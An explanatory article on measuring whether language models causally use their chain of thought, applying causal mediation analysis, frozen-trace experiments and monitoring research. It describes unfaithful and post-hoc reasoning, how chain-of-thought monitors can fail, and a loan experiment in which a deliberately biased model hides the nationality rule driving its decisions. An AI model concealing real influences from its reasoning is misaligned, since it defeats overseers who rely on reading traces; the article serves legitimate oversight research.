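# Testing whether a language model uses its chain of thought: activation patching and counterfactual reasoning

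## What it means for a model to use its chain of thought

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace or just a trace, is the reasoning text that a large language model generates between a question and its final answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, then answer 30 cm. Chain of thought began as a prompting trick in 2022, when models did better on simple logic and maths problems if users told them to think step by step, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers have trained "reasoning models" that write traces without being told to.

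A model's answer comes after its chain of thought but does not always result from it. This matters because developers already monitor chains of thought to catch misbehaviour (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026). An overseer who finds nothing wrong in a chain of thought has learned little if the model reached its answer some other way.

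### How a transformer gets from question to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the standard architecture for language modeling (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers. The vector at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

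Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, every position produces a query, a key and a value, which are vectors computed from its hidden state. The layer compares the current position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The restriction to current and earlier positions dates from the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

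After the final layer, the model converts the last position's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. It stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025, *Hold Onto That Thought*) to avoid recomputing them. So when the model in the triangle example produces "30", it can attend to the stored keys and values for "5 cm" and "12 cm", as well as those for every word of the working. The architecture doesn't force the model to use the working to produce the answer.

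The architecture explains why written working can help. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, so a result computed in layer 30 can get back to layer 2 only through a written token, which enters the stack again at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace at some point. An immediate answer from Qwen3-8B can use at most 36 layers of successive computation, while an answer after 200 tokens of working can use many times more if those tokens carry the intermediate results.

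### Two routes and an early answer

The question can therefore affect the answer directly, through attention from the answer back to the question, or by way of the trace, when the question shapes the working and the working shapes the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write the process as a product:

P(trace, answer | question) = P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

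The last factor contains both routes. If the question has no effect on the answer through the direct route, it drops out of that factor, leaving P(answer | trace). Wang and colleagues define a faithful process as one that meets this condition, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "faithful". For example, a misleading cue in the question could distort the reasoning in the trace, and that reasoning could then determine the answer. The condition would hold even if the trace never mentioned the cue.

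"The trace" can mean the words or the hidden states at their positions. Those states form while the question is in view, so they can hold information that the words do not. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to summarise each block of its reasoning and then continue without access to the block. Normally, the stored keys and values for a summary are computed while the block is still visible. When *MEMENTO* kept each summary's wording but recomputed its keys and values without the block, accuracy on thirty competition maths problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The hidden context there was earlier reasoning, not the question, but the mechanism is the same. Pasting the words of a trace under a new question and copying its hidden states across are therefore different experiments and can give different results.

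A model may also arrive at an answer before it starts writing the trace, for example when adding small numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network combines something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") with features that calculate the sum, which requires no written steps. An early answer could influence both the trace and the final answer, and the two would then match without either having caused the other. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, call this "explaining", as opposed to "reasoning", in which the model draws its conclusion from the steps.

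This is more commonly called post-hoc reasoning. The model writes it after it has in effect settled its answer, and that earlier answer drives the final one. An early guess alone does not make a trace post-hoc. A model could lean towards 32 at first, then work through the triangle and finish at 30, in which case the guess did not affect the answer. Post-hoc reasoning can still influence the outcome, because an early answer can bias the working, which then determines the final answer. Editing the trace would then change that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) presents behavioural signs of post-hoc rationalisation on ordinary prompts. Finding an early answer inside the network requires the probing and steering experiments described in a later section.

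### Four claims about a trace

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute summed up the state of knowledge for Quanta Magazine in three points: reasoning traces improve results, the text doesn't necessarily reflect the model's internal process faithfully, and much of the text can be removed. These points concern accuracy, faithfulness and use, which people often confuse with one another and with a fourth question, whether the model needs its chain of thought.

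- The trace improves accuracy if the model is right more often with a trace than without one.
- The model needs the trace if it could not have given this answer without one.
- The model uses the trace if some change to the content of the trace would change the answer or its probability. This is causal use.
- The trace is faithful if it gives a true account of what led the model to its answer.

The triangle is enough to distinguish all four. The counts in the table below are invented, and the copied hint is an example from Barez and colleagues.

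| Imagined case | Improves accuracy | Needed | Used | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: the model answers 30 every time, with or without a trace. It writes that 5-12-13 is a standard triangle with perimeter 30, which is how it got there. Edits to the trace leave the answer at 30. | no | no | no | yes |
| Working: the model is right 60 times in 100 without a trace and 95 times with one. The trace lists the steps that produced the answer. Changing 13 to 14 in the trace moves the answer to 31. | yes | no | yes | yes |
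| Copied hint: the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". The trace presents 32 as a fresh calculation. Writing 30 there instead brings back the answer 30. The model is right 20 times in 100 with or without a trace. | no | no | yes | no |
| Unmentioned nudge: without a trace the model almost never reaches 30. With one it does so 70 times in 100, or 90 if the prompt remarks that the answer is a multiple of ten. Errors in the working change the answer. The trace never mentions the remark. | yes | yes | yes | no |

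Any two columns differ in at least one row, so no two of the claims are equivalent. Real models supply similar cases.

A model can depend on its chain of thought even when the trace barely improves its accuracy. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed this in an early study of a 175-billion-parameter assistant that is now long obsolete. The researchers cut each trace short after every sentence, asked the model for an answer, and scored how often that answer differed from the one it gave after the full trace. A higher score meant more dependence on the trace. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the score was 0.26, the second highest of eight tasks. HellaSwag (text completion) and MMLU (exam questions) both scored 0.12, although the trace lowered accuracy on HellaSwag from 71% to 66%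 and raised it on MMLU from 68% to 71%.

Cases where a model uses its chain of thought without needing it are just as easy to find. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced parts of models' working with random content. GPT-4's accuracy at addition only fell from 0.998 to 0.994, but its accuracy at multiplication fell from 0.816 to 0.040. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long "thinking" section, then a set of steps, then the answer. Corrupting the steps while leaving the thinking section intact cut its accuracy at addition from 0.996 to 0.278. The thinking section presumably already contained a correct sum, but the model followed the bad steps anyway.

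A model could in principle need a trace without using its content, if all it needs is room for extra computation. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 result from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace. Lanham and colleagues also tried dots but found no gain in accuracy on any of their tasks, so this possibility should be tested for each model rather than assumed.

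Korbak and colleagues distinguish needing a chain of thought from merely tending to think out loud. Bürger and colleagues count a trace as necessary for an answer if the model would give that answer with probability below 0.01 when answering immediately. Need in this sense depends on the model and the task, and it shrinks as models improve. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent frontier models are getting better at answering without a trace, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring.

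Showing that a trace is necessary rules out the simplest kind of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model already had the answer, but the trace can still leave out something important. Bürger and colleagues gave models a difficult medical-diagnosis task and compared how often they reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. The calculation is the same as for the unmentioned nudge in the table. If the remark raises correct answers from 70 to 90 in 100, then at least (90 − 70)/90, or 22%, of the correct answers were influenced by it. Among correct diagnoses for which the trace was necessary, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

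Post-hoc reasoning is also different from unfaithful reasoning. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, as in the recall case, and that reasoning can mislead even when it is not post-hoc.

### Why the question takes an intervention

Reading a trace cannot show whether the model causally used it, because a working derivation and a rationalisation can be identical. The triangle trace is correct, orderly and ends in 30 in either case. Mistakes are a little more informative. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16 and then, without comment, adds 13 to the other sides. The reader can infer that the 16 was not used to calculate the total, but not where the 13 came from.

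Looking for a resemblance inside the network has the same problem. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal concepts active during a model's chain of thought with those active when the same model answers directly, across five models and four datasets. The overlap was generally high, but how much the shared concepts drove the answer varied substantially from layer to layer.

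Comparing accuracy with and without a trace does not isolate the effect of the words, because removing them also removes the extra computation that came with them and often the instruction that produced them. The comparison also uses averages, so if traces correct ten answers and make ten others wrong, accuracy stays the same. Conversely, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) point out in *Bypassing the Rationale* that a gain in accuracy does not show that the model's internal computation depends on the text.

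Some researchers instead compare individual answers, and treat getting the same answer with and without a trace as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. This is weak evidence at best, because a model might recall 30 when it has to answer immediately but calculate 30 in its trace when it has room to write. The answers would then match even though the second depends on the trace. Matching answers are also a poor guide to faithfulness. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that they occurred mostly on questions where the model held a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithful traces were more likely where the belief was weak.

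The question influences both the trace and the answer, so the two will tend to agree whether or not one causes the other. An intervention removes the question's influence on the trace, because the experimenter sets the trace instead. The experimenter can change the trace while keeping the question fixed, or change the question while keeping the trace fixed. The next section uses these two interventions to define indirect and direct effects, respectively. In the triangle example, the simplest intervention is to replace the model's 13 with 14, change the total to 31 so that the working stays consistent, and ask for the answer. If the model now tends to answer 31, it is using the trace. If it still answers 30, the result is harder to interpret, because the answer may never have depended on the working, or the model may have recalculated from the question and overridden the planted error.

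## Direct, indirect and total effects

An experimenter can change the question, the trace, both or neither, which makes four possible runs. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, give a convenient pair of questions: "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and the same question about Neptune. The trace for Vulcan notes that one god rules the sea and the other fire. The trace for Neptune notes that both are gods of the sea. Call the Vulcan question and its trace "old", the Neptune question and its trace "new", and the reply "yes" answer B. Suppose a model gives answer B with these probabilities, which are invented:

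| | Old trace | New trace |
|---|---|---|
| Old question | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| New question | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Without intervention, the model pairs each question with its own trace, which gives the values 0.2 and 0.9. To get the mixed values, 0.3 and 0.7, an experimenter has to put one question's trace after the other question.

Changing the question and letting the model write a new reasoning trace raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.9, a total effect of 0.7. Changing only the question raises it to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.1. Changing only the trace raises it to 0.7, an indirect effect of 0.5. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.6. The remaining 0.1 of the total effect is the interaction, because the new question adds 0.1 to the probability under the old trace but 0.2 under the new one.

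### Definitions

These quantities come from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate the direct effect of an exposure from its effects through an intermediate variable, or mediator. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl (2001) adopted their "pure direct effect" in *Direct and Indirect Effects* and renamed it "natural".

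x₀ is the old question and x₁ is the new one. R(x) is the trace the model writes for question x. Y(x, r) is 1 if the model gives answer B to question x with trace r in place, and 0 otherwise. E[ ] is the average over repeated runs.

| Effect | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total (TE) | E[Y(x₁, R(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))] | 0.7 |
| Natural direct (NDE) | E[Y(x₁, R(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))] | 0.1 |
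| Natural indirect (NIE) | E[Y(x₀, R(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))] | 0.5 |
| Interaction (INT) | E[Y(x₁, R(x₁))] − E[Y(x₁, R(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₁))] + E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))] | 0.1 |
| Controlled direct (CDE) | E[Y(x₁, r)] − E[Y(x₀, r)] | one value for each r |

It follows that TE = NDE + NIE + INT.

Natural effects use traces the model would write, while the controlled direct effect uses a trace the experimenter picks. Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because that effect is measured with aspirin at its untreated level, which is zero, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If the experimenter fixes aspirin at a positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

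Pearl found no controlled version of the indirect effect, since holding variables constant cannot remove the direct effect. Paul and colleagues nevertheless report a "controlled indirect effect" for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They keep the question fixed and replace one GPT-4 reasoning trace with another. This measures how much the answer depends on the supplied text, but not how much of the question's effect passes through the model's own reasoning, because a small model might never write what GPT-4 writes.

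Pearl also gave formulas that build the natural effects out of simpler quantities, now known as mediation formulas:

NDE = Σᵣ [P(B | x₁, r) − P(B | x₀, r)] × P(r | x₀)

NIE = Σᵣ P(B | x₀, r) × [P(r | x₁) − P(r | x₀)]

The sums run over every possible trace r. The first formula averages the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the model writes each trace for the old question. The second keeps the old question and changes only how often each trace occurs.

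To see them work, suppose the model only ever writes one of two traces, "their domains differ" or "their domains match". For the old question it writes "match" 20% of the time, and for the new question it always does. The probabilities of answer B are:

| | After "differ" | After "match" |
|---|---|---|
| Old question | 0.075 | 0.7 |
| New question | 0.15 | 0.9 |

The controlled direct effect is 0.075 with the "differ" trace and 0.2 with the "match" trace. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.1. The natural indirect effect is 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.075 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.5. Both results agree with those calculated from the four cells.

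The direct effect can also contain some interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-way split in which the INT above is the "mediated interaction" and the natural direct effect divides into a controlled direct effect and a "reference interaction". This division depends on the reference trace. With "differ" as the reference, the direct effect of 0.1 splits into a controlled direct effect of 0.075 and a reference interaction of 0.025.

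### The shares depend on the baseline

People usually want to know what fraction of the total effect went through the trace. That fraction depends on whether the interaction between the prompt and the trace is counted in the direct or the indirect effect, which depends on whether the prompt or the trace is changed first.

| Order of changes | Direct | Indirect | Indirect share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
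| Question, then trace | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 86% |
| Trace, then question | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 71% |

Each row adds up to 0.7. Pearl's version of this result uses the direct effect of the reverse change, from Neptune back to Vulcan. Making that change while keeping the Neptune trace lowers the probability of B from 0.9 to 0.7, a direct effect of −0.2. The total effect is the forward indirect effect minus this reverse direct effect, or 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7.

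The terminology is also inconsistent. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the exposure at its old value, which gives 0.5 here. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) reviews the same framework but describes the natural indirect effect with the exposure at its new value, which gives 0.6. Robins and Greenland used separate names, "pure" for the effect of 0.5 and "total" for the effect of 0.6.

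Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, argue that having two answers is not a weakness, because it exposes the original question's hidden assumption that the total effect consists of two parts that do not interact. To find out whether there is any mediated effect on top of a direct one, they recommend changing the exposure first. For a language model, it is easier to publish all four cells and let readers do the subtraction they need.

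Interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain proteins and then acts with them against a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works.

A multiple-choice test could produce the same pattern. Suppose the old trace ends "so the first option is right", the new trace ends "so the third option is right", and B is the third option in the new question but is not an option in the old one. A model that always follows its trace answers B only when both the question and the trace are new, so its indirect effect is zero even though the trace determines every answer.

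### Why medicine cannot observe the mixed cells

To observe a mixed cell in a patient, a doctor would have to withhold the drug, record how much aspirin the patient takes, and then give the same patient the drug while holding aspirin at the recorded dose. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that the second step is usually impossible because the patient has already gone through the first.

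Nguyen and colleagues imagine a student, Bo, whose college readiness is 4 without a preparation course and 9 with it. The course also raises Bo's self-awareness. If Bo took the course but self-awareness stayed at the level it would have without the course, readiness would be 7, so the direct effect is 3 (7 − 4) and the indirect effect is 2 (9 − 7). No data set could contain the 7, since even a crossover trial, in which each person gets both treatments in turn, would at best reveal the 4 and the 9. Robins and Greenland showed that such a trial cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

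The usual assumption is cross-world independence, which in the notation above means that Y(x₁, r) is independent of R(x₀). For Bo, this means that the self-awareness Bo would have without the course gives no information about how ready Bo would be with the course and self-awareness set to a given level. Nobody can observe both, because one belongs to a world where Bo doesn't take the course and the other to a world where Bo does. Breum and colleagues note that critics' main objection is that even an experiment cannot verify the assumption.

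It can also fail without showing in the data. Robins and colleagues construct an example with ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that can harm some patients' eyes. Participants in a trial get ivermectin or a placebo at random and can use a clinic that treats the side effect. People outside the trial choose whether to take ivermectin and have no clinic. The exposure is being in the trial, the mediator is taking ivermectin and the outcome is eyesight. People who would choose ivermectin on their own are also more likely to accept treatment at a clinic, so their choice in the world without a clinic predicts their eyesight in the world with one. The mediation formula would therefore give the wrong direct effect, and an experiment that randomised both trial membership and ivermectin would not reveal the problem.

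Without the assumption, researchers can only put bounds on the effect. If the probabilities in the two-trace example came from a medical trial with a yes-or-no mediator, the mediation formula would give a direct effect of 0.1. The bounds in Robins and colleagues would guarantee only that the effect lies between −0.10 and 0.15, so it could be negative or positive.

### Why sampled text makes the effects estimable

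A language model can start a new run with no memory of earlier ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, contrasts this with people, who cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, and with medical treatments, which cannot be undone. An experimenter can therefore save the trace from the old question, insert it into a fresh run with the new question, and read the answer. This combination of new question and old trace is the mixed cell.

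The proof of the mediation formula shows what this buys. The probability of answer B with the new question and the old trace is

Σᵣ P(Y(x₁, r) = 1 | R(x₀) = r) × P(r | x₀)

= Σᵣ P(Y(x₁, r) = 1) × P(r | x₀)

= Σᵣ P(B | x₁, r) × P(r | x₀)

The first line splits the probability by trace. The second drops the condition R(x₀) = r, the step that requires cross-world independence. The third replaces the hypothetical answer with the answer the model actually gives when run on x₁ and r.

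The second line holds by construction for sampled text. With the model's weights and sampling settings fixed, the tokens in the context determine the probabilities for the next token. The only randomness comes from drawing tokens, and the software makes new draws for the answer. The question and the trace tokens therefore determine the distribution over answers, regardless of which question the trace came from. The model has no counterpart to the ivermectin patient's general willingness to accept treatment, which persists from one world to the other.

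An early answer inside the network can shape both the trace and the final answer, but it is not such a trait, because the model computes it from the tokens in its input. In a mixed run, the model computes a new early answer from the new question, and the early answer from the old run has an influence only through its effect on the words of the old trace. If the new early answer affects the final one without going through the trace, that influence counts towards the direct effect. Post-hoc reasoning therefore tends to produce a large direct effect and a small indirect one.

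The last line of the proof is hard to apply to observational data because the new question and an old trace hardly ever occur together. For example, a trace that discusses Vulcan will almost never follow a question about Neptune. Forcing the trace solves this, but the forced trace may be text the model would not have written, a problem discussed in later sections.

Robins and colleagues also avoid cross-world assumptions, by splitting the exposure into parts that a trial could assign separately. In their smoking example, a cigarette delivers nicotine and other toxins. If nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins don't affect blood pressure, then a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would measure the direct effect. With a language model, the experimenter can separate the parts without making a new product, by showing the model one question while it writes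 the trace and another while it answers. Breum and colleagues describe a four-arm trial that would assign such parts in every combination, and the four cells are the arms of that trial.

This argument requires r to contain every token the model generated between the question and the answer, so a summary of the trace is not enough. The argument also does not apply to models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text, because there are no words to hold fixed. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies such models and intervenes on the vectors instead. For models that write out their reasoning, the mediator here is the words of the trace, so any change the question makes to the hidden states at those words' positions counts towards the direct effect. Activation patching, covered later, treats the hidden states as the mediator.

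### Estimating the effects

The estimate takes six steps:

1. Choose N pairs of old and new questions, and decide what counts as answer B in each pair before running anything.
2. Sample K traces for each old question and K for each new one.
3. Run every trace under both questions in its pair, which takes 4K runs per pair.
4. Score each run, either as 1 or 0 for a sampled answer or as the model's probability of B.
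5. Average the K scores in each cell, then subtract cells to get the effects for that pair.
6. Average each effect over the N pairs. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the N pair-level effects divided by √N.

In step 4, the probability is the better score when it is available. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends next-token probabilities because they remove the noise from sampling an answer, but only for evaluations without chain-of-thought reasoning. The method works here if the answer is a single token, because the trace is already in place when the model answers, though the noise from sampling the traces remains. The paper also advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) just to reduce noise. Lowering it is also a problem for mediation because it changes how often the model writes each trace, and so changes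 the effects themselves.

To work through one standard error, suppose a study has 100 question pairs and 20 traces per question, and scores each sampled answer as 1 or 0. In 60 of the pairs, the old question gets answer B in 2 of 20 runs with old traces and 18 of 20 with new ones, so the indirect effect is 0.8. In the other 40 pairs, the counts are 7 and 8, so the indirect effect is 0.05. The mean indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5.

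The 60 pairs are each 0.3 above the mean and the 40 pairs are each 0.45 below it. The variance is (60 × 0.3² + 40 × 0.45²)/99 = 0.136, the standard deviation is 0.369, and the standard error is 0.369/√100 = 0.037. The 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.43 to 0.57.

Runs on the same question resemble one another, so 20 of them carry less information than 20 runs on different questions. Treating the 2,000 runs in each cell as independent would ignore this and give a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/2000 + 0.7 × 0.3/2000) = 0.014, less than half the correct figure. Miller found an error of similar size in real data. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 when calculated as if the questions were independent and 1.34 when clustered by passage.

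Likewise, if several pairs are paraphrases of one original, the analyst should treat each original as a single unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Generating more traces per question lowers the standard error only up to a point. In the worked example, infinitely many traces per question would lower it from 0.037 to about 0.035, while doubling the number of question pairs would lower it to 0.026. But when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, noise from sampling answers was typically larger than noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated samples helped a lot. A small pilot run will usually show which kind of noise is larger.

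Many published experiments use few questions and sample each one repeatedly. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and generated 45,000 responses, but from only 50 queries. Each model produced 5,000 responses per condition. That is plenty for a claim about those 50 queries, but the sample size for a claim about queries in general is 50, so the standard error of a response rate could be as high as 0.07, ten times what 5,000 independent responses would give.

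### Signs and scores differ between papers

Paul and colleagues measure effects on accuracy by subtracting the new value from the old, the reverse of Pearl's convention. They report a natural indirect effect of 56.3 for ChatGPT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. This means that accuracy fell by 56.3 points when they replaced the trace with one for a changed problem, so the effect would be −56.3 under Pearl's convention.

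For a yes-or-no question, the reversed sign and the choice of answer to score can cancel out. In the Poseidon example, changing the trace lowers the probability of "no", the right answer to the old question, from 0.8 to 0.3, so old minus new is again 0.5. With more than two options, they don't cancel. A new trace might turn a right answer into a wrong one other than B, which would count as an indirect effect on accuracy but not on the probability of B.

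The scale used to measure the effects also matters. For simplicity, we assume that the four probabilities from the start of this section come from a single pair of questions with one trace each. The logit difference between B and the alternative is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a probability of 0.2 becomes ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the model always gives its most likely answer, accuracy is 1 for any probability above one half and 0 for any below.

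| Score | Total | Direct | Indirect | Interaction | Indirect ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 71% |
| Logit difference | 3.58 | 0.54 | 2.23 | 0.81 | 62% |
| Most likely answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Scoring only the most likely answer hides the direct effect completely, because 0.2 and 0.3 both round down and 0.7 and 0.9 both round up. A single paper can also mix scales. Paul and colleagues measure indirect effects by accuracy in their experiments, but use logits for the "indirect effect" in the loss function that trains a model to follow its trace. Readers can compare numbers from different papers only after checking the sign, the scored answer and the scale.

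Some negative effects are real rather than a result of the sign convention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use Pearl's sign convention and score the probability of an answer suggested by a hint. The new question adds the hint to the old one, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favours that answer. They examined traces that contained no mention of the hint. The professor hint had an indirect effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero in all three small models on all three datasets, so part of its influence passed through reasoning that didn't mention it. But when they put the hint in the prompt's metadata, Qwen-3-32B had a *negative* indirect effect on both datasets tested, meaning that the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

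Pearl cites an older example of opposing direct and indirect effects, a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots directly while preventing some by preventing pregnancies. In such cases, it doesn't make sense to express each effect as a percentage of the total. With a direct effect of 0.3, an indirect effect of −0.1 and no interaction, the total effect is 0.2, so the direct share is 150%.

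## Holding the reasoning fixed while the question changes

Measuring the direct effect, the change in the answer when the question changes but the trace does not, takes five steps:

1. Ask the original question and save the trace.
2. Change one fact in the question.
3. Put the old trace after the changed question, in the place where the model's own reasoning would go.
4. Close the reasoning section and let the model give its answer.
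5. Do the same with the original question, and subtract.

Step 5 has the model answer the original question again because forcing a trace can, by itself, change the answer. Both runs should therefore go through the same process.

### Setting up the test

The edit to the question has to change the answer when the model reasons afresh, because otherwise there is no total effect to divide into direct and indirect parts. It should change as little else as possible, and the fact it changes should preferably be one the old trace doesn't mention. A control edit, such as changing an applicant's age from 51 to 52, is also useful. If it changes the answer as often as the edit of interest does, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance itself rather than to the edited fact.

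The forced trace needs the same line breaks as a natural one, and the same special markers that chat models use to separate the user's message, the reasoning and the answer. Saving the trace as tokens prevents the software from splitting the text differently the second time. With reasoning models, the experimenter puts the text right after the marker that opens the thinking section. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* used this position because the model continues from the inserted text as if it had generated it, whereas it may treat text in the prompt as instructions from the user.

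The same technique can vary the model that answers instead of the question. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, recorded reasoning traces for addition problems from three successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, then had the model at each stage answer from the other stages' traces. All three were about equally accurate when given traces from the same source, and all three did better with traces from the final stage. The extra training therefore improved the traces the model produced, not its use of them.

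All of this requires control over the text that follows the user's message, which many commercial interfaces don't allow. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, so users can't save the full trace. An outside researcher can paste reasoning into the user's message, but this measures how the model treats reasoning that someone else gives it. If the interface lets researchers write the start of the model's answer, they can also have the model reason in its visible answer and test that text. Testing the hidden trace itself requires an open model or the developer's cooperation.

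### The loan experiment

In *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up on LessWrong, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the frozen-trace test on a model they had deliberately biased. They started with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, and a set of invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application listed the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and then recommend approving or rejecting the application.

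They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt (eight here) and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response earned up to 0.5 points for using the right format, up to 0.5 for giving a valid recommendation and up to 2 for giving the correct one, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The content of the reasoning did not affect the score.

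The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed the rule about 99.5% of the time, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, usually in a recap of the application.

Nationality did affect the rest of the reasoning. Two applications differed only in nationality, and both described a 65-year-old administrator who earned $63,265 and spent $64,355. When the applicant was Canadian, the model wrote that the $1,090 shortfall was too small to be a major concern, but when the applicant was American, it treated the same shortfall as a sign of financial strain and a high risk of default.

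The researchers then took 1,200 responses whose traces did not mention nationality and changed the nationality in the prompt. They kept each trace fixed and had the model recommend again at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The researchers concluded that nationality affected the recommendations mostly through the trace, with a smaller direct effect.

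The effect can be measured by how often the model gives the recommendation that matches the new nationality. The model almost never does this under the old nationality, and does it about 15% of the time when only the nationality changes. The direct effect is therefore about 0.15, out of a total effect close to 1. If the 1,200 applications were all different, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/1200), or about 0.01.

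The 85% pools two directions of change, from American to Canadian and the reverse, which could hide an interaction. Suppose each direction made up half the cases and the model always follows the rule in normal runs. If 85% of recommendations survived in both directions, then changing an American into a Canadian has a direct effect of 0.15 on approval and an indirect effect of 0.85, with no interaction. But if every rejection survived and only 70% of approvals did, the average would still be 85%, while the direct effect would be 0, the indirect effect 0.7 and the interaction 0.3. Separate figures for the two directions would show whether there is an interaction.

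### Copied conclusions

Two commenters on the post thought 85% was surprisingly low, because the recommendation is nearly explicit in the frozen traces. The sample trace for the Canadian ends with the conclusion that the applicant is likely to repay on time, and the one for the American ends with the conclusion that he may have trouble making payments. The model then only has to translate that conclusion into "approve" or "reject". One of the commenters had run similar toy experiments and had always found a direct effect of zero when freezing the whole trace.

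The natural direct effect averages P(B | x₁, r) − P(B | x₀, r) over the traces r. If every trace ends in a verdict, and the model copies that verdict whatever the question, the two probabilities are equal for every trace and the effect is zero. This holds whether the model reached the verdict through its written reasoning or chose it from the applicant's nationality before writing a word. Holding a trace fixed together with its conclusion therefore tests whether the model follows the conclusion, but reveals little about the steps before it.

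Models don't always copy, though. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on three-digit addition. In the traces used, the last step of the working gives the total and the next sentence repeats it. When the researchers altered the total, the model repeated the altered number only about half the time and otherwise wrote the original sum. So when the trace contains its conclusion, a direct effect near zero is likely but not guaranteed.

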